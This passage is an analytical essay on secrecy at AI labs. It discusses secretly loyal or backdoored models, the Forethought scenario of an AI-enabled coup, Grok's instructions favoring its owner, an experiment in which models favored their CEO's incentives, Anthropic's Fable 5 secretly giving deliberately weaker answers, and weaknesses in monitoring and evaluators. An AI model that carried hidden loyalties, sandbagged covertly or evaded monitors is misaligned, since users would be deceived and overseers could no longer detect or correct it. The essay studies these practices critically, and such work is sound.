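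Another fear is losing control of the model. A thief might copy it, or a government might seize the lab, and a hidden loyalty would make the model keep obeying its original makers. This safeguard makes sense only if the makers remain the better controllers for as long as anyone uses the model, and if the model can distinguish a theft from a lawful transfer.

Hidden behavior in a model is easier to defend when it guards against theft, but guarding against theft doesn't require secrecy. Phone makers advertise that owners can lock a stolen phone remotely, because thieves have less reason to take a phone that will stop working. If engineers could build a similar lock for AI models, a lab would do well to announce it.

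Hidden behavior is much harder to justify as a defense against a lawful government takeover. If Congress voted to nationalize AI development, officials would think they controlled a system that secretly answered to a private company, and no voter would have agreed to that. Anyone who later bought, hacked or took over the company would also gain its hidden control of the system. Suppose a lab is 90% sure that it is the safer controller today, but each year there is a 10% chance that less careful people take charge of it for good. After four years, its confidence should be about 59%, just below the 60% needed to justify concealment in the earlier illustration of self-trust.

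An executive might also distrust the lab's own future leaders. A model that secretly guarded the founders' mission could resist a successor who wanted to trade safety for profit. This also assumes that today's leaders understand the mission better than their successors will, even though those successors will know more about AI. If the founders are wrong, their successors can't correct the mistake because they won't know about the model's hidden goal.

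A secret guardian would also interfere with safety research. Researchers test whether models hide their aims or resist correction, and the guardian would do both. The lab's staff would discover it unless the executive weakened their tests, and weaker tests might miss dangerous aims that nobody intended. Founders of countries often want to bind later governments too, but they usually do it with a published constitution that people can amend.

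### How a hidden loyalty could lead to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the fullest account of the danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that AI more capable than human experts could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. One way would be to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey a single leader. Another would be to gain exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. Secret loyalties in AI systems would make a coup possible even if the law required those systems to serve the public.

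They think a hidden loyalty would most likely benefit an executive at a leading AI project, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also arrange one. In April 2025, they thought it would be very hard to put one into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. That protection depends on human staff. If AI systems took over AI research, a chief executive could have them make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which could eventually run military equipment.

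In one scenario, the US government puts Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he orders that all future systems be secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

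Reeves starts from something close to the responsible-actor premise. His fear of the Pentagon could be reasonable, and stopping a war might save many lives. But the loyalty continues after the danger has passed, and nobody else can tell him that he has become dangerous himself.

The scenario assumes AI far beyond what existed in 2025 and armies willing to let it replace soldiers. Detection might also improve as fast as concealment does. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still rated the models well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. Human staff would therefore probably have had to help create a hidden loyalty or overlook it, and any of them could have reported it.

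Forethought recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups or insert hidden loyalties, and that they audit the models, training data and code. It also recommends security strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Developers should tell others what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, and give several independent parties access to advanced capabilities. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

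Some of these safeguards conflict with premise 4, since wider access to powerful AI gives more people a chance to misuse or leak it. Developers could reduce that risk by vetting who gets access. A determined leader might also dismantle many of the safeguards before attempting a coup, but a chief executive can't abolish government oversight alone. Forethought adds that even powerful people have reason to support strong protections before they know who will be able to seize power. For example, an executive who trusts himself completely might still want protection from his competitors.

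### Favoritism without an order

Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an AI company's leaders ordered a hidden loyalty in a model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-designed one would be hard to find. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs can miss narrow loyalties. But a lack of proof either way is no reason to suspect a particular company.

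The closest public examples come from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered that its chatbot Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for the change, and the company reversed it. That July, users noticed that a newer version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The company said the model had inferred on its own that it should align with its maker. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered either behavior.

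A recent experiment makes such accidents more plausible. In 5,757 trials, *Loyalty Capture* (2026) asked eight leading models for recommendations on investments that would cost a fictional company money at first and pay off later. The recommendations favored the personal incentives of the chief executive the models reported to, even at the company's expense. Control tests suggested the models were not simply reacting to the company's circumstances, such as how close it was to an earnings target.

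No one had given these models a secret order, so if a deployed model favors the head of the company that made it, investigators can't infer that the head arranged it. A company head who did arrange it could blame ordinary sycophancy. To tell the two apart, investigators would need records of how the company trained and instructed the model.

### What labs have concealed from users

Companies have concealed less dangerous things about their models, and several cases are well documented. When OpenAI launched its o1 models in September 2024, they reasoned at length before answering, but users saw only a summary of the raw reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, which meant not training the model to make it presentable. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In early 2025, OpenAI made the summaries of some newer models more detailed.

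OpenAI announced the restriction and gave its reasons, so this was withholding. The monitoring argument is good because a model's unpolished reasoning might reveal a hidden aim. However, monitoring by the company protects users only from aims the company doesn't want the model to have. If a company's leaders had ordered the aim themselves, hiding the reasoning would help conceal it.

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that it was switching their conversations to a model they had not chosen. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models that reason more carefully. After users complained, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switches were temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

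OpenAI's reason was to protect vulnerable users, not to prevent a catastrophe. The policy was public, but users who didn't know about it had no reason to ask about a switch. A short notice at the time of the switch would have preserved nearly all the benefit, although some distressed people might have taken it as a rejection.

The measures in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, were instead aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argued that the copies probably wouldn't keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This argument is the information-hazard half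 of premise 4, though the copying also threatens Anthropic's revenue.

On March 31, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, though not the model itself. The developer alex000kim (2026) found that the code contained decoys meant to spoil the data of anyone trying to copy Claude, and the security firm Trend Micro also lists them among the code's features. Mapmakers have similarly added fake streets to catch competitors who copy their maps. The decoys were deceptive, but they were aimed at people breaking Anthropic's rules, which makes them much easier to defend than giving a paying customer bad advice.

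A developer later discovered that Claude Code had also been checking for signs that users were in China or connected with a Chinese AI lab, and marking its messages to Anthropic accordingly. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026), a report on the Chinese site iFeng, dates the feature to April. Anthropic had not told users about it or listed it among the software's changes. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, said it began in March as an experiment to detect unauthorized resale and distillation. He said Anthropic had since adopted stronger measures and had been planning to remove the feature, which it did in July.

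The discovery led Alibaba to class Claude Code as high-risk software and ban its staff from using it (Shen, *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, 2026). Chinese authorities then warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying information to Anthropic without their consent (CNA, *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). Anthropic defended the measure as necessary for security (Hale, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, 2026). China's government has its own reasons to discourage American software, but the code did collect information that users didn't know they were giving.

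Secrecy may have helped the experiment at first, since copiers who know what a company is looking for can hide it. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) openly discussed newer methods and estimated that they had cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. These methods include restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). At least some defenses evidently still work after a company announces them.

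### A safeguard that users could not see

The closest documented parallel to a model that quietly hinders rivals is Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Users could see when most of its safeguards took effect, because a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. For requests about developing frontier AI, such as designing the specialized chips it runs on, Fable 5 would deliberately be less effective without notifying the user. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

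Anthropic's reason included nearly all of the argument from high stakes. It worried about speeding up other developers whose AI might be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

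Anthropic described the policy in its system card, so the policy itself was not secret. But few users were likely to find the description on their own in a 319-page document, and those who did still couldn't tell whether the policy was being applied to them.

Researchers objected strongly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as consistent with Anthropic's principles, but called the hidden measure the damaging part of the safety story. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon told *Wired* it was reversing the policy. By June 11, requests that triggered this safeguard also went to an Opus model, and users could see the change.

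Anthropic's quick reversal suggests that the company didn't consider the secrecy essential. The episode also shows how such secrecy can complicate safety research. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm, so a rival that received deliberately weakened answers could not have known whether Anthropic had intended them or Claude was misaligned.

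### Whether published rules can exclude hidden aims

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behavior that the company wants its models to have. According to the document, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself," according to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay from the *California Law Review*. The constitution also treats concealment as a sign that someone is using or acquiring power illegitimately.

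This is an open version of the plan to protect a mission from a lab's future leaders. It limits what they can ask of Claude, but anyone can read the limit and argue about it. In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude not to give a deliberately weaker answer while pretending to do its best. The original Fable 5 safeguard did to customers what this rule forbids.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly limits a model to goals that follow from its legitimate instructions, in a section called "No other objectives." OpenAI says the section also covers the company's own intentions, including a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It promises never to intentionally compromise models' objectivity through the standing instructions it gives them in products like ChatGPT. OpenAI also argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based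 on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. The same argument counts against a model that secretly hinders users its maker considers dangerous.

These rules would make a hidden loyalty a clear breach of public commitments. But a rule that Claude should refuse Anthropic's requests works only if Anthropic trains Claude to follow it, and leaders who wanted a hidden loyalty could train the model differently. Lawfare makes the general point that the company that builds and configures the model holds the real power. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for alignment that creates no legal liability. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the constitution doesn't specify who must approve changes.

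Outsiders can check some of this by testing the models. If a model routinely favored its maker when giving financial advice, researchers could probably find out. But if a hidden loyalty affected only one conversation in a million, an auditor who tried 10,000 typical conversations would have about a 1% chance of encountering it. Raising the chance to 95% would take about three million conversations, and even those might miss the behavior if it depended on circumstances the auditor never thought to test.

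The two Anthropic cases came to light in ways that can't be relied on to expose a hidden loyalty. A developer could find the markers in Claude Code because the program runs on users' computers, while the models run on the company's servers. The public learned about the Fable 5 safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it. To check for something a lab's leaders wanted to hide, an auditor would need access to the training data and code, as Forethought recommends, and a way to confirm that the public is using the model produced from that data and code.

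## When secrecy can be justified to those it is kept from

An auditor who looks for a hidden loyalty in an AI model has to see training data and code that a lab can't safely publish. Labs therefore have to share some secrets with only a few trusted people. Philosophers have disagreed since the 19th century about whether the people left out must be able to accept the arrangement.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

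As a utilitarian, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick judged acts by how much happiness they produced for everyone affected. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he argued that it might be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". He reasoned that an act that does good by itself may still do harm if other people copy it in situations where it doesn't work, and secrecy prevents them from copying it.

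Suppose that breaking a promise would do 10 units of good, but that if people heard about it they would trust promises less, at a cost of 20 units. Breaking the promise openly loses 10 units, while breaking it secretly gains 10. Sidgwick also saw that people who believed this would make too many exceptions for themselves, so he thought utilitarians should mostly keep the doctrine quiet. (He put it in a published book, though a long and difficult one.)

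Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), after the residences of British colonial governors. He pictured a few administrators who know the real reasons for the rules and govern a population that simply obeys. The administrators manage other people instead of reasoning with them. Williams also doubted that anyone could live this way for long. Someone who really values honesty doesn't treat it as a device to drop when the expected benefits change.

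Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in their 2010 article *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They argued that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that secrecy sometimes makes the difference between right and wrong. This needn't involve a ruling class, because anyone might face a situation where secrecy makes that difference.

They also thought that Sidgwick's view, which philosophers call esoteric morality, explains why some utilitarian conclusions seem so repellent. The standard example is a surgeon who could secretly kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. If people approved of such killings, nobody would trust a hospital. We may therefore be right to condemn the surgeon even if this one killing would do more good than harm.

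I think they are right that a strict consequentialist can't rule out secret exceptions. But their argument is about which acts are right, and a lab's leaders also need to know whether they can recognize a right act. In the example of the promise, secrecy is worth attempting only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. With Conjecture's figures for leaks, the expected gain is about 5.5 units if five people know, but there is an expected loss of about 5.7 if 30 people do, and frontier AI projects employ far more than 30.

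### Public rules about secrets

Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that a democratic government may deceive people only through practices they can debate and consent to in advance. She applied similar reasoning to official secrecy in *Secrets* (1982). Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), likewise asked officials to justify secrecy in public even when they can't reveal the secret itself. Thompson later summarized the idea as a requirement that first-order secrecy have second-order publicity, meaning that a government that hides the contents of a file must still make public its rules for deciding which files to hide.

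Unmarked police cars are a simple example. Drivers know that such cars exist but not which ones they are, and they can ask their representatives to end the practice. The cars still work when the practice is public.

Anthropic and OpenAI's handling of the cryptographic flaws mostly passes this test. Anyone with a bank account has good reason to accept a rule that labs announce the danger but withhold the attack, and knowing about the rule makes people safer. A user in Brazil might still object that the labs told only the US government. MIRI also announced its secrecy policy, which let donors and researchers object to the policy without seeing the research.

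The invisible safeguard in Anthropic's model Fable 5 fails the test, even though Anthropic published the rule and hid only its application. A researcher who received a deliberately weaker answer would never know, whereas a driver stopped by an unmarked police car finds out at once and can contest the ticket. Honest customers had little reason to accept secretly weakened answers when Anthropic could visibly switch them to a weaker model instead, as it soon did.

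The policy was unjustified because the people it affected had good reason to object. The researchers' complaints alone don't prove this, since people also object to sound policies. A hidden loyalty can't be justified to its targets, for the simpler reason that it stops working once they know about it.

The publicity test challenges step 5 of the argument from high stakes, the moral claim that a developer may set aside openness when enough is at risk. But an executive who applies the test alone will probably imagine a sympathetic audience. Even a published rule can be abused, so someone outside the company has to see what it is withholding.

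### Evaluators inside the labs

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models earlier that year for a broader pilot study of the risks from AI agents.

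That summer, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack increased the pressure for closer access. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Amodei made a similar commitment that month and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

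In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. OpenAI had also given both safety and commercial reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4, but in Anthropic's case an outsider would see some of the material and could try to judge which reason applied.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026).

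On November 16, OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published their terms in detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
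| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the evaluator sees | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What the company can hold back | It can require redactions but cannot veto a report | It can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | It can request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private |

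OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Delay is sensible if an evaluator finds a security flaw that the company needs to fix, but it could also keep bad news from the public until after a product launch.

The restriction on internal-only models matters more. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds, even though outsiders know least about internal models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This should help directors who might otherwise depend on the chief executive for information, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

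Employees are often the best source of information about what a company has overlooked, but OpenAI controls much of the evaluators' contact with them. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

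Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an evaluator from publishing rumors as fact. But if an employee reports that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no other evidence survives, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

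The other two evaluators have different jobs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He welcomes the program as a whole but thinks it falls well short of what Altman had promised.

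These arrangements are mainly useful for testing premise 3, the belief that one's own lab is the safer one. A lab is poorly placed to judge this because it knows its own practices far better than its rivals'. METR will have access to both Anthropic and OpenAI and could compare them, even if it can't tell either one the other's secrets. Evaluators can also test premise 4 by checking whether the material a company redacts would help a rival. If every leading lab accepted such evaluators, they could test premise 2 as well, because each lab could learn whether the others would keep an agreement to slow down.

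### What a public reader cannot check

Anthropic publishes periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, and sends evaluators a fuller version. METR has reviewed these since before it got its new access. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one early model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this, so it relied partly on its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

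Readers could have spotted some of those weaknesses if the survey had been public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) is a harder case. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But the internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

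Someone who read only Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake. After METR's review, the same reader knows that the hidden evidence is unfavorable but not how unfavorable. If Anthropic had published the examples, an outside engineer could have judged whether they were trivial lapses or signs of a serious flaw. The examples might also have helped an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade the monitors. That information hazard is real, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the withheld material poses it.

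Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Low risk that comes from limited abilities does little to support premise 3 and will probably not last as models improve.

The review also took place under older terms. METR saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although METR made minor changes after receiving its comments. A veto matters even when a company doesn't block a particular review. Suppose evaluators would criticize a company in 30 out of 100 reviews, and the company would block 20 of those 30. The public would see 80 reviews, of which only 10 (12.5%) would be critical. Anthropic's decision to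 let this criticism appear counts in its favor, but removing the veto was still an improvement.

The new access soon led to a more difficult case. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR disclosed that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

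That is the information-hazard half of premise 4, and it is plausible, since details of how a lab uses AI to do research could be very useful to a competitor. But METR also found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. The public has to trust Anthropic about the need for secrecy and METR about what the evidence means.

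Some of the differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report seem less dangerous to reveal. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described research as faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It is hard to see how learning that 1.97 was a better summary than "less than 2" would help a rival build a better model. Anthropic may have just been summarizing an uncertain estimate, but its summary left out the important possibility that the speed-up was above two.

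METR also drew a public conclusion that Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Publishing detailed evidence also lets rival labs copy safety techniques that work, which legal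 and social obstacles usually keep them from learning about in private.

As Cotra concedes, redactions make that ideal impossible to reach fully. Evaluators can still practice second-order publicity by disclosing what kind of evidence they saw and which conclusions depended on it, as METR did in a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Letting a second evaluator examine the same redacted evidence separately would be a further improvement, because the public would not depend on one group's reading of it.

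### Leaks and captured evaluators

A lab that shares a secret creates another place from which someone could steal it. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up a bill on publicly available models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterward.

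The new arrangements reduce this danger by keeping evaluators on the labs' own equipment. The remaining risk is probably small next to the risk from employees. If 3,000 employees and six evaluators are all equally likely to leak, the evaluators raise the expected number of leaks by 0.2%. If only 100 employees can see the most sensitive material, the increase is 6%. That is more serious, but still modest compared with the value of what a good critic might find. An evaluator who works at several labs is a more valuable target, though, because a thief could steal from all of those labs at once.

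The more worrying objection is that the company will capture its evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges argues that auditing rules would force an accountant with such ties to step aside, that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

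The banking precedent partly supports this concern. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks and found that examiners deferred too much to the institutions they supervised. One person told the reviewers they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Bank examiners at least have the backing of a regulator that can impose penalties, which METR lacks.

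So far METR doesn't look like a captured evaluator, since it has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But companies tolerate criticism more easily when it does them little harm. The real test of METR's independence would come if it concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic could respond by withdrawing METR's access.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make evaluators more independent. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some factories, assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund, and having other people recheck some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely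 to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI is misaligned, and the experiment can't show which of its changes helped most. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, as the factories did. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. It could go further by letting an outside body pick from a list of qualified evaluators and by guaranteeing them access for a fixed term. Anthropic would then find it harder to dismiss an evaluator for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

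### What the law requires

Voluntary access depends on the company's continued goodwill, so some governments have begun to require disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

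This only partly addresses the worry that a lab could build AGI and use it in secret for months. The company sends the state a summary of its own assessment, and the state does not inspect the model. The law also exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so their contents stay confidential under a public rule, much as Thompson's formula allows.

The requirement tests the half of premise 4 that concerns interference. A lab may no longer decide by itself that officials would only make things worse if they knew. It has little reason to fear this office, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives the office no power to shut down a model. But penalties this small may not deter a company with billions in revenue, which could treat a fine as a business expense.

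SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which gives employees a way to challenge premise 3. A worker who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and the company may not retaliate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

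These protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who finds evidence of a cover-up while working on something else would have to rely on more general laws. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. That limit is reasonable when the evidence contains a dangerous method, but much less so when it only shows that a company has broken a promise. OpenAI's former staff agreements could stop people from revealing even a broken promise.

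New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has no whistleblower provisions, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

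The European Union relies on its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models and to report serious incidents. They also agree to use independent evaluators in many cases and not to punish workers who take concerns to the authorities. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on such models, and EU whistleblower law has covered breaches of the act.

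A company must submit the European report when it puts a model on the market. A lab might therefore not have to report a system it kept entirely for its own research, so California's requirement is more useful for detecting a secret AGI project.

The state laws may not last in their present form. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In October 2026, Congress was still considering a federal bill, and a leaked draft from Anthropic would have replaced some state rules. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic said it would change the wording.

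A national law could be an improvement if it required companies in every state to report on internal models. But if Congress canceled the state requirements without replacing them, labs could again decide for themselves whether to tell officials about unreleased systems.

Officials might also misuse what they learn. California may pass the summaries to the federal government, where an agency could use them to pick a lab to pressure or to find capabilities it wants. This fear is reasonable, because the NSA stayed silent for a long time about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. Officials can also fail to protect secrets. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

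The danger depends largely on what a lab must hand over. An official who learns that a model can find serious software flaws cannot do much with that knowledge alone, while an official who obtains the model can use it to attack people. A law can require labs to disclose what their models can do without requiring them to hand over the models. It can also require that the information go to more than one institution, so that legislators or a court would know what an agency had learned and could ask how the agency used it.
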